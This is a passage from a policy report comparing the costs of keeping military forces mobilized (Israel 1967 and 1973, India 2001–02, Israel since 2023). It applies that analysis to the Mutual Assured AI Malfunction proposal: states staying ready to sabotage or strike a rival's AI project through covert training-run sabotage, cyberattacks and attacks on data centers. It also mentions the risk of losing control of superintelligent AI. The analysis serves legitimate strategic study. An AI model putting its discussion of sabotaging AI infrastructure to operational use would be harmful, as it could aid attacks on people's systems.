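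This has a limit, because no offer below 60 will stop the state from attacking. A rival who stalls because he wrongly expects the other side to back down rather than attack brings on the war. He may also misjudge the limit, since his opponent has good reason to overstate it. Gavish's third possible Egyptian plan, to sit in Sinai and exhaust Israel, made sense only if Israel would rather back down than fight.

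### Where 1967 fits

The holding cost is the only one of the rule's values with a usable estimate for 1967. It was at most about IL 8 million a day in lost output, plus fuel, wear and supplies. We don't know the daily chance of a settlement or of an Egyptian first strike. We also don't know the values of a settlement, an attack, standing down and being struck first, and ministers would have disagreed about all of them. There is no agreed way to convert pounds into lives or deterrence.

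We know more about the direction of change. Between 28 May and 4 June, a settlement began to look less likely and an attack more attractive, while the daily cost of waiting stayed about the same. In the example, this is like going from a 5 percent chance of a settlement to 3 or 2 percent. The cost would have been decisive at 3 percent but irrelevant at 2 percent, and we can't tell from the evidence which figure is closer to the truth.

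The band was probably narrow for anyone who shared the generals' fears. Suppose a minister thought that an Egyptian first strike would kill 5,000 more Israelis than an Israeli attack would, and that the chance of such a strike was 1 percent a day. Each day of waiting would then have meant 50 more expected deaths, and the lost output, at most $2.7 million a day, would hardly have affected his decision. The cost should have mattered more to ministers who thought Egypt was not about to attack, but most of them wanted to wait.

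Even with better numbers, the answer might not be certain. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining any single war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Israel's cabinet might have given the Americans one more week, even with the same fears and bills.

The value of standing down is the easiest of the unknowns to estimate. It was much lower than in 1960, when Ben-Gurion could quietly end a small call-up. Standing down in 1967 would have meant publicly accepting the blockade while several Egyptian divisions remained across the border. If most ministers saw very little value in that, any pressure from the cost of staying mobilized was pressure to attack, because they had ruled out the peaceful way to end that cost.

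## Long mobilizations after 1967: Israel in 1973, India in 2001–02, Israel since 2023

If the daily cost of keeping forces mobilized tends to push governments into war, it should have done so in other places and years too. Israel went through several war scares before Egypt and Syria attacked it in October 1973. India kept about half a million soldiers on Pakistan's border for ten months from December 2001. Since October 2023, Israel has called on its reservists far more than it had planned to under its doctrine. The cost mattered in all three cases, but it is hard to find a decision to attack that it explains.

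### False alarms before October 1973

In November 1972 the Mossad reported that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had ordered his army to open fire along the Suez Canal at the end of December. Prime Minister Golda Meir called in her advisers, and Israel State Archives' *December 1972* summarizes their discussion. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, put the chance of an Egyptian crossing at "close to zero". David Elazar, the chief of staff, accepted the estimate but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat could do "illogical and stupid things". Sadat then dropped the plan for the time being.

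On 24 April 1973 Zeira told Meir and other ministers about new reports that Egypt and Syria might start a war within a month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. At a meeting that month in Meir's home, the minister Israel Galili said Israel might avoid the danger by agreeing to talks on a return to the previous border. Meir opposed full withdrawal and did not pursue the idea, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown*.

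Zeira again doubted that war was coming, but Elazar and Moshe Dayan, still defense minister, put the army on an alert called Blue-White. It lasted until August, and no attack came. Estimates of its cost range from about $10 million to $35 million, well under 1 percent of Israel's annual output. Much of the money went to equipment and to forming new units sooner than planned, and the army seems to have called up far fewer reservists than in 1967.

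Many accounts of the October war hold that this expense made Israel's leaders slower to mobilize when the next warnings arrived. There are two ways it could have done so. They may have been unwilling to spend the money again, or they may have trusted Zeira more because he had been right in the spring. The second would have happened even if Blue-White had been free. (It is also possible that Sadat held back partly because he saw Israel preparing, in which case the alert worked and Zeira got the credit.)

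### The late call-up in October

On 3 October 1973 Meir's advisers heard that a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack was unlikely, and nobody disagreed. She decided to bring the matter to the cabinet on Sunday 7 October, but the war began the day before.

On Friday 5 October Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert but left the reserves at home. Concern about money could explain this, since conscripts are already in uniform and cost little more on alert than in barracks. So could concern about provoking Israel's neighbors, because putting the regular army on alert is less visible than calling reservists away from their jobs.

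At about 4:30 the next morning, Zeira reported that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and at 8:05 Meir met her advisers. CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010) translates parts of the minutes. Dayan wanted to call up 50,000 to 60,000 reservists and add the rest if things got worse, because a full mobilization would look as if Israel was starting a war. Elazar wanted 200,000. He thought that foreign governments would react no differently to 200,000 than to 70,000, and that anyone not called up that day would not be ready until Monday. He said it was better to be accused of starting the war "as long as we win".

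Neither Dayan nor Elazar mentioned money when they argued over how many reservists to call up. This is unsurprising, because Dayan's plan would have postponed the larger call-up by only a few hours. Meir chose Elazar's plan at 9:25 a.m., and the attack began at about 2 p.m. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones. Elazar later admitted that "casualties would have been fewer" if Israel had called up the reserves a day or two earlier, according to JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*.

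The government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its partial report of April 1974, the commission criticized an "unjustified delay" in mobilizing. It held that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week before the war. It gave three reasons for the intelligence failure:

- Intelligence officers clung to a theory, which Israelis call "the conception", that Egypt would not attack until it could strike Israel's airfields and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.
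- Zeira had promised the army enough warning for an orderly call-up.
- His analysts explained away the warnings they received, taking the Egyptian build-up for an exercise.

The Agranat Commission did not list the cost of the spring alert among its reasons for Israel's late mobilization in October 1973. It blamed senior officers and largely cleared Meir and Dayan, which many Israelis thought unfair, so its report doesn't settle what motivated the politicians. But later writers have also mostly explained the delay in other ways.

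Several writers think Israel's leaders expected the regular army to hold in 1973. Makovsky (2023), in *Miscalculations and Legacies*, quotes Mordechai Gazit, a senior official under Meir, who argued that "complete trust" in the standing army kept the leaders from mobilizing. The Israeli colonel Moni Chorev writes in *Surprise Attack* (1996) that they delayed because they were confident of absorbing an attack without excessive losses. Shmuel Even's INSS study, *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, finds that Elazar and Dayan both misjudged how hard it would be for the regular army to hold out until the reserves came.

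The Pentagon's official history, by the OSD Historical Office, says Meir and Dayan also counted on at least two days' warning, enough time to mobilize. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, attributes the late call-up to fear that full mobilization would cause escalation and to a belief that the Arab armies were only exercising. Avi Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* traces the surprise to psychology and organization.

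Ynet's *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory* does hold Blue-White partly responsible, and judges that it failed the politicians and weakened the army. That could be right even if the expense was not the reason, because an alarm that comes to nothing makes the next one less believable, whatever it cost.

Cost probably influenced the design of the reserve system, which relied on early warning, more than it influenced the decisions of that week. Once the army had a promise of 48 hours' warning, mobilizing on weaker evidence looked unnecessary. If the expense contributed to the delay in mobilizing, it made Israel less ready rather than more inclined to attack.

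The saving was small. Calling up 50,000 to 60,000 reservists six days before the war would have taken 300,000 to 360,000 days of civilian time, compared with at least two million during the three-week waiting period of 1967. Even five false alarms of that size would have taken fewer working days than the 1967 wait.

On the morning of 6 October Israel also had a much more urgent reason to strike first than it had in 1967. Elazar said Israel's air force could destroy Syria's by noon and that this would save many lives. Dayan refused to allow a strike even five minutes before the enemy opened fire. He and Meir later said they had feared losing American support. Israel's leaders did not attack, even though the opportunity would be gone within hours, because they thought they would lose their only ally by striking first and could bear being struck first.

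### India's ten months on the border

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen attacked India's parliament in New Delhi and killed nine people. India blamed two militant groups based in Pakistan. Within a week it ordered Operation Parakram, its largest mobilization since the 1971 war, and sent about 500,000 troops to the border and the line dividing Kashmir. Pakistan deployed perhaps 300,000 in response. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

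India's best chance of a quick strike passed early. Its main attacking formations were based deep inside the country and took about three weeks to reach the border. By then Pakistan's army was in position. On 12 January 2002 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned the two groups and promised not to let anyone use Pakistani territory for terrorism. The Americans, who needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, were pressing both governments to hold back.

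War looked close again in May, after gunmen killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' wives and children, at an army camp in Jammu. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told troops to prepare for a decisive battle. The United States and other countries advised their citizens to leave India, which alarmed Indian businesses. In June Musharraf assured an American envoy that he would end infiltration into Kashmir for good, and the tension eased. But most of the army stayed where it was until October.

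India's government later told parliament that 798 soldiers had died during the operation, more than the 527 India lost in the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan. Many of the 798 died laying or clearing mines, or in other accidents. The government put the cost of the operation at 80 billion rupees, or about $1.6 billion.

Spread over ten months, that is a little over $5 million a day, or about 0.4 percent of India's daily output. Israel in 1967 was losing up to 24 percent of its daily output. India's figure is extra government spending and Israel's is lost output, but the gap is too wide for that difference to matter much. India was using regular soldiers whom it would have paid and fed anyway, and few factories lost workers. The mobilization did wear down the army. Troops spent a summer in the desert with little leave, and vehicles and ammunition wore out.

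On 16 October 2002, a week after state elections in Indian Kashmir ended, the government announced that it would pull the army back from the international border. It said the forces had achieved their objectives. The elections had gone ahead despite militant violence, so the government could claim a success and had one less reason to keep the army at the border. The strain on the troops was also a factor, and by then few people expected an attack. Critics in India said that infiltration had not stopped and that Pakistan had not handed over the men India wanted. Admiral Sushil Kumar, who led the navy when the operation began, later called it a punishing mistake.

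India therefore paid to keep its forces ready for months and then sent them home without a settlement, an option that the decision rule allows but popular accounts of 1967 tend to leave out. The cost probably encouraged India to stand down. But nuclear weapons reduced the value of attacking so much that even a much higher cost might not have led to war, so the case doesn't show what India would have done against a rival without them.

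### Israel's reservists since October 2023

Before 2023 Israel had been using its reserves less and less. Until the 1980s national insurance paid reservists, so the army could use their time almost for free. The state then began charging the army for days above a quota, and in 1995 it moved the whole cost into the army's budget. Even and Yashiv describe yearly use falling from 10 million days in 1990 to a few million by the mid-2000s. Training also suffered because it was easy to cut.

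After Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, the army summoned about 250,000 reservists, according to a Hebrew study of the defense budget by Manuel Trajtenberg and colleagues. The army's own figure for the peak is 230,000, according to All Israel News, while some press reports at the time gave figures as high as 360,000. Many reservists served for four months or more, although the law normally limited an ordinary soldier to 54 days of reserve duty in three years.

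Israel's labor force had grown to about 4.5 million, so 250,000 reservists were between 5 and 6 percent of it, and 360,000 would have been 8 percent. The 1967 call-up, at full strength, took about 24 percent of the country's workers.

The call-up since 2023 has gone on for much longer. The Bank of Israel found in its annual report that an average of 30,000 reservists were on duty at any time in 2025, according to Globes' *Young reservists in no rush to find civilian jobs* (March 2026). That is about 11 million days of service, or 2.4 for every person in the labor force. The three-week waiting period in 1967 took between 2.4 and 3.9 days per worker, so 2025 roughly matched the lower estimate, even though the fighting had eased that year, with a ceasefire from October.

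As a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the cost in lost output is also within the range estimated for the waiting period. The Finance Ministry puts the loss at about 50,000 shekels a month for each reservist. For 30,000 reservists, that comes to 18 billion shekels a year, or around 0.8 percent of GDP.

Discussions of this war often cite a much larger number, the Bank of Israel's estimate that the economy produced NIS 177 billion less than its earlier trend implied, or more than 8 percent of a year's GDP. But reserve duty was only one cause. In 2025 the labor supply was about 3.6 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Lower participation in the labor force and the absence of reservists and their spouses together accounted for 55 percent of this shortfall, and the loss of foreign workers accounted for most of the rest. The army's estimate of its direct costs, NIS 222 billion,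 leaves out the output lost to reserve duty, as the army's former finance chief, Gil Pinchas, told Ynet.

Israel's labor market had much less slack in 2023 than in 1967. Unemployment averaged 3.5 percent in the first nine months of 2023, compared with more than 12 percent in early 1967. *The Labor Market in Israel in 2024 in the Shadow of War* (Debowy, Epstein and Weiss, 2024) reports that unemployment rose to 9.6 percent in October on a broad measure that counts people away on reserve duty. In December 2023 reservists were more than half of the men temporarily absent from work. Most of the absences ended within months, but employers could not easily find replacements. Amir Yaron, the governor of the Bank of Israel, said the Bank had looked at credit, raw materials and labor to see why output had not caught up, and that the main problem was a shortage of workers. The shortage also pushed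 up wages and prices. This supports the idea that recession made the 1967 call-up easier to bear.

Reserve duty also burdened families, according to the same report. About 20 percent of reservists' wives with jobs worked fewer hours than usual in 2025, compared with 10 percent of other employed women. On average, 13 percent were temporarily absent from work, compared with 8 percent of the others. Some people in their early twenties put off looking for a permanent job because they expected the army to call them up again.

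Reservists have also become less willing to report for duty. In October 2023 more people came than the army had summoned. By the spring of 2025 Israeli press reports put turnout in some units at 60 to 75 percent, though the army gave higher figures. State spending on reserve pay fell from NIS 26 billion in 2024 to NIS 21 billion in 2025, but the number of days served fell faster. The Bank concluded that the army was increasingly paying people for days they did not serve, partly because the government had not raised the daily rate. The army is presumably doing this because it has trouble filling its ranks.

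All of this service took place during a war, so it can't show whether the cost of waiting pushes a government to attack. It does offer some evidence about whether Israel could endure a long mobilization, which Matti Peled doubted in June 1967. Since 2023, Israel has kept reservists in uniform for more than two years, though a smaller share of its workers than in 1967, and its economy still grew by 2.9 percent in 2025. It managed this by releasing most of the reservists after the first months and calling them back in turns. Doing that in 1967 would have left fewer troops facing the Egyptian army.

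The government has also looked for cheaper soldiers. Trajtenberg and colleagues estimate that a month of service costs the economy about NIS 27,000 for a conscript and NIS 48,000 for a reservist, so they accept longer conscription as a temporary measure. The Bank of Israel wants the army to draft more ultra-Orthodox men, most of whom don't serve. It estimates that drafting another 7,500 a year would eventually add 20,000 conscripts and save NIS 9 billion a year. Reforms like these take years, so they would not have helped Eshkol.

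Early in 2026 Israel waited again, this time for a possible war with Iran. A Ynet columnist wrote that the wait had already lasted several times longer than the one in 1967. Its cost is hard to separate from that of the wider war. Before fighting with Iran began, the government had approved mobilizing 40,000 reservists at any one time, less than 1 percent of the labor force, and it expanded the call-up considerably only afterwards. So this wait was probably cheap by the standards of 1967, but it still ended in war. Because much of the decision lay with Washington, it is a poor test of how Israel responds to its own costs.

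### Cost, window and exit compared

| Episode | Holding cost | Was the chance to strike fading? | Way to stand down | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, May–June 1967 | Up to 24% of daily output | Yes, over weeks | Accept the blockade with Egypt's army still in Sinai | Attacked |
| Israel, October 1973 | Low, with the reserves at home until the last morning | Yes, within hours | None once the attack was certain | Waited and was attacked |
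| India, 2001–02 | About 0.4% of daily output, and 798 deaths | Yes, in the first weeks | Pakistani promises and completed elections | Stood down |
| Israel since 2023 | About 0.8% of output in 2025 | Already at war | Ceasefire in October 2025 | Kept calling up reservists in turns |

The one decision to attack, Israel's in 1967, came in the case with the highest daily cost. But Israel's chance to strike was also fading, it lacked a good way out of the crisis, and its enemies had no nuclear weapons. Any of these could explain the difference. A fading chance to strike was not enough by itself, since India in 2001–02 and Israel in 1973 both let one pass.

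The main difference between India in 2001–02 and Israel in 1967 seems to be that India had an acceptable way to back down. India could point to Musharraf's promises and an election, while Israel would have had to leave the straits closed. But India's way out is easier to call acceptable because we know India took it. Musharraf made his first promises in January, and India stayed on the border for another nine months. If Vajpayee had attacked in May, historians would probably say that those promises were worthless and that India had no acceptable way to back down.

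We can't estimate how often costly mobilizations end in war from three episodes, especially since they weren't chosen at random. They are well known because they were dramatic or expensive. A fair estimate would need a list of every time a government paid to keep forces ready, including alerts that ended quietly and are now little remembered, like that of December 1972. A list drawn from famous crises tends to miss these, so it will probably make readiness look more dangerous than it is.

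## What a state would have to keep ready to stop a rival AI project

A government that wanted to be able to stop a rival's AI project would also have to pay to stay ready, though it would not have to take workers out of its factories. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the best-known case that governments will want this ability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither would survive.

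### The MAIM proposal

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might quickly design weapons its rivals could not counter, perhaps including ways to defeat their nuclear forces. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project whether they expected it to succeed or go wrong.

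The clearest trigger for disrupting a rival's project is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs were doing this in a rival state. The response would escalate in steps, each giving the rival a chance to back down before the next. States would begin by spying on the project, then move to covert sabotage that spoils training runs, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers. Beyond that are wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

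Hendrycks and his co-authors expect restraint because AI projects are hard to protect. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that knew this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, and so would not attempt it. Because the threat is to disrupt the project rather than to take revenge, it could work even if nobody could prove who was behind the sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the argument, predicts that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) will become the default.

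The US government does not seem to have adopted it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy a significant gap in American policy. The strategy it recommends would instead threaten sanctions and other penalties to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI.

### Whether anyone could tell when to act

A government can count a rival's chips and data centers much more easily than it can find out what the rival's researchers have discovered. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials and financial markets in January 2025. Better algorithms had helped it use much less hardware than American companies did. Washington might also make the opposite mistake and think China was racing to build superintelligence when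 it was stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. More spying would help, but the rival might suspect that the spies were there to steal its methods.

There may also be no distinct moment to detect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI systems will take over research gradually, so a rival can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), think the early stages of this shift are arguably already visible, because AI engineering now relies so heavily on coding agents. MIRI also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat.

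Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also say a threat doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a recursion would be harder to notice than a grid failure, because a rival could start one inside a building where ordinary AI work had gone on for years. Israeli officials and American intelligence disagreed in 1967 about whether Egypt was about to attack, even though the evidence was tanks in an open desert.

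### How long sabotage would delay a project

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects have continued at a slower pace. But there have been few such exercises, and their results depend on how effective the organizers assume sabotage is.

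The effects of physical attacks might not last much longer. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country can rebuild its data centers or move training elsewhere. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that the company told customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery. So a few drones can disable large facilities for some time. But these were commercial sites in small countries without nuclear weapons, and losing them didn't require Amazon to give up a project.

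Technical progress also shortens the effect of an attack. Better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). If that continued, an attack that destroyed half of a rival's chips but left its researchers at work would set it back by roughly eight months. This is a crude inference, because better chips would shorten the delay and having fewer chips for experiments would lengthen it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not to halt it permanently.

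Hendrycks and Khoja accept that sabotage might not stop a determined rival. They think it would still help, because the rival would have to spend research money on protection, and because it would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. But if each attack delays the rival by only months, a state has to stay ready to attack again and keep paying for that readiness after the first strike, whereas Israel expected to send its reservists home once it had won.

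### Whether a nuclear power would believe the threat

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr argues that either country would need nuclear weapons to hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

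Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments grasp what is at stake, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Their second point is a fair answer to the worry about false alarms, since a frightened government might attack with or without a written doctrine, but it is a weaker answer to doubts that a state would launch missiles at a nuclear power.

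Covert sabotage is a more believable threat because states already practice it, but it probably causes the shortest delays. Sabotage may also become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect AI projects to improve their security, perhaps by using large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws. A state that could no longer get into a rival's systems could threaten only missile strikes.

### The parts of readiness and who would pay for them

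The table lists what a state would have to maintain. Apart from the figures, most entries are inferences from how governments and companies usually do such work.

| Measure | When the cost falls | Who mainly pays | Does it wear out? | Public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on the rival | Every day | Taxpayers | Yes, as projects move and change | National totals only |
| Access to the rival's networks | Heavily at first, then as upkeep | Taxpayers | Yes, sometimes overnight | Secret for any particular target |
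| Forces on alert | Equipment once, crews and upkeep daily | Taxpayers and the crews | Slowly, through fatigue and wear | Defense budgets, which rarely separate it |
| Protection of one's own data centers | Mostly during construction, then guards and security staff | AI companies, perhaps with state help | Slowly for walls, faster for software | Value of the hardware at risk |
| Trade restrictions | Every day, in lost sales | Chip companies and their suppliers | Yes, as buyers find substitutes | Some company accounts |
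| Slower AI development at home | Every day | AI companies, investors and users | The loss grows if rivals continue | Indirect evidence only |

Intelligence agencies would do much of this work anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja say that spying on rivals' technology and preparing ways to disrupt it are already part of the agencies' job. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the task to the Cold War, when each side kept lists of the other's airfields, missile silos and supporting facilities. Unlike an airfield, a data center may change purpose, training a dangerous model one month and answering customers' questions the next, so the list is useful only if somebody knows what each building is being used for. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence and does not publish how much of that is spent on Chinese AI.

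Specialists may need months or years to gain access to a rival's networks, and the rival can end that access by replacing equipment, fixing a flaw or noticing an intruder. The state may be unable to regain it, whereas an Israeli reservist who went home in June 1967 could have been back with his unit within days. A government that has access may therefore fear losing it by waiting, regardless of what it costs to maintain.

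Most of the aircraft, submarines and missiles needed for a strike already exist. Keeping some of them on alert adds the cost of crews' time, maintenance and updated targeting. India's mobilization in 2001–02 cost a little over $5 million a day. A force aimed at data centers would need far fewer people but more expensive equipment, so it could cost more or less per day. A state that took the threat seriously would also have to prepare for retaliation, which could cost more than preparing the strike.

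Protecting data centers means protecting private property that much of the economy relies on. Kahn (2026) reports that the Iranian attacks on Amazon disrupted banking and payments. A modern cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid, so its owner also has to worry about power lines and substations.

Writers disagree about whether such protection is wise. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities so that nobody could hope to destroy them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. But MAIM works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy hardening as a drastic escalation. A government that follows their advice saves some money on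 hardening but accepts that others can sabotage its own AI industry.

Trade restrictions hurt the rival while they are in force, so they are partly mild sabotage and partly preparation for it. Their effect on the rival fades if it learns to make its own chips. They also cost the sellers money. In May 2025 the chip designer Nvidia said that new US limits on exports to China would cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter, or nearly $90 million a day. Lost sales are not the same as lost profits, and the US government has changed the limits since. Even so, one company's shareholders can bear a larger daily loss, in dollars, than the whole Israeli economy did in 1967.

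### What delay costs a developer

A state that would sabotage a rival for starting an intelligence recursion could hardly start one itself. MIRI therefore reads MAIM as including limits on a state's own AI development. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy doesn't require such limits because it doesn't try to control the pace of development.

This report has no direct measure of what a day's delay costs an AI company, but the figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* allow rough estimates. If a $3–5 billion cluster has a useful life of four or five years, each day it stands idle wastes about $2 million to $3 million. That is close to the upper estimate of Israel's lost output in 1967, $2.7 million a day, though a dollar then bought perhaps ten times as much. But a ban on training more advanced models would not leave the chips idle, because the company could use them to serve its customers. The company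 would probably keep paying its researchers, who account for a quarter to half of development costs.

A company that has finished a model but can't release it also loses money because the model becomes cheaper to match. If the computing power needed to match it halves every eight months, the cost of doing so falls by about 8 percent a month. A model that took $1 billion to train, roughly what the largest training runs may cost by 2027, would lose about $80 million of its replacement value in the first month. This leaves out the customers the company could have had, who may well matter more.

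The largest loss could be the company's lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in the spring of 2025. A six-month American pause would therefore let Chinese companies catch up if they kept going, but American companies would lose little of their lead if the Chinese paused too. The loss from slowing down depends heavily on what the rival does, whereas Israel lost the same output each day in 1967 whether or not Egyptian soldiers were also missing from work.

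### How this differs from a call-up

Full mobilization took roughly a quarter of Israel's workers, and their families, employers and customers all noticed. If readiness to stop a rival's AI project occupied 100,000 Americans, which is probably an overestimate, that would be about 0.06 percent of a workforce of roughly 170 million. Many of them would be soldiers, analysts and security engineers who already had these jobs, and few households would see any change.

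The public would therefore put less pressure on the government to end the standoff. In 1967 wives and mothers gathered outside the prime minister's office because the army had called up their husbands and sons. People are unlikely to demonstrate over the working hours of a cyber unit, especially if its work is secret. If AI development were halted, however, investors would see share prices fall, employees might lose their jobs, and people who use AI at work would have to wait for better tools. Companies losing money every week would also have the means to lobby the government effectively. They could press it to strike the rival or to lift the restrictions, and lifting the restrictions would usually be simpler for them.

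But secrecy makes readiness less useful as a signal. Egypt could see that Israel had called up its army. A state with access to a rival's AI systems can't prove it has that access without helping the rival find and close the way in, so it may spend money for years maintaining a threat that the rival doesn't believe.

Readiness against an AI project would also be harder to end. Most of the cost of Israel's call-up would have ended when the reservists went home. A government that gave up the option of attacking would still want to monitor the rival's project and protect its own data centers, and Mazarr would have a government fund both while promising never to strike first. Only the extra expense of keeping a strike ready counts as a holding cost, and that might be a small part of the total unless staying ready also meant pausing the country's own AI development.

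## Whether the cost of that readiness would favor acting over waiting

The rule that applied to Israel in 1967 also applies to a state that stays ready to stop a rival's AI project, whether or not it has paused its own AI development. The state should strike if the expected gain from waiting for a settlement is smaller than the holding cost plus the expected loss from the rival moving first. Here the settlement is an agreement to limit AI that each side can verify, and the danger is that the rival first reaches a decisive capability, meaning AI powerful enough to let it dominate other states. The state makes this choice every month rather than every day, and a strike can be anything from covert sabotage to a missile attack.

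### An open race and a pause

The values below are illustrative, not forecasts. An agreement is worth 100, and losing the race is worth 0. A strike is worth 40, because it might provoke retaliation and would only delay the rival. The chance of an agreement is 3 percent a month.

In the open race, neither side has slowed down, and a state gives up little by staying ready. In the other case, the state has stopped training more advanced models while it waits for an agreement, and its rival has slowed down too.

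| | Open race | Own development paused |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance that the rival gets there first | 5% | 1% |
| Monthly holding cost | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Expected gain from waiting a month | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Expected loss, without holding cost | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Expected loss, with holding cost | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Value of waiting as long as it takes | 36 | 38 |
| Value of striking | 40 | 40 |
| Value of standing down | 29 | 50 |
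| Best choice | Strike | Stand down |

Standing down means something different in each column. In the open race, the state gives up its ability to strike and the rival carries on. The rival then has less to fear, so the chance of an agreement falls to 2 percent a month. A state that has paused stands down by restarting its own development. The rival speeds up in response, which makes its chance of winning and the chance of an agreement 2 percent each. (This leaves out the chance that the state itself wins, and the chance that somebody loses control of the AI.)

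In the open race, the danger from the rival is enough reason for the state to strike, even if readiness were free, because 2.0 is already more than 1.8.

In the case of the pause, the holding cost changes the state's best choice from waiting to restarting development. Waiting would be worth 75 without the cost, but the cost lowers its value below that of a strike, which is worth 40. The cost would lead to a strike only if the state thought restarting was worth less than 40, perhaps because it expected to lose control of its own AI.

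Even then, a strike might not end the expense. Suppose a government paused because nobody knew how to control the most advanced models. Nobody would know how after the rival's data centers were destroyed either, so the pause would have to continue. As in Coe's argument about Iraq, war saves only the costs that victory removes. If a strike would end just a third of the cost of the pause, the government should wait.

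### What a strike would gain

The result for the open race depends heavily on what a strike is worth. By the earlier rough estimate, destroying half of a rival's chips would set it back about eight months. Suppose the rival can't win during that time, talks go on as before, and both sides then return to their starting positions. The chance of an agreement in those eight months is about 22 percent, which makes the strike worth 49, or 13 more than waiting.

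That gain doesn't account for retaliation. If the state considers nuclear war as bad as losing the race, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below 26 percent. If the state values nuclear war at −100, a 9 percent chance of it cancels the gain.

A government whose data centers have just burned down may also refuse to negotiate. If it refuses for the full eight months, the attacker gains nothing from the strike, because the two sides return to the same position with no agreement. Delay helps only if the attacker can use it, for example to negotiate, to catch up or to make its own AI safer.

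Fast progress makes the danger more urgent but also makes a strike less useful. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continues, the world will buy roughly as much AI computing power in the next nine months as in all the years before. A country that could buy chips freely might replace even very large losses within a year, though export limits would slow China.

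Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the trigger for a strike, AI systems doing AI research on their own, is getting closer. The American company Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's plans, however, have become more cautious. It had aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but The Decoder reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now expect AI to do a significant fraction of the company's research by then, alongside people.

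These figures can't be turned into a monthly probability. They also describe American companies, so they are better evidence of the danger China's government might see than of the danger facing Washington.

### What the models of an AI race leave out

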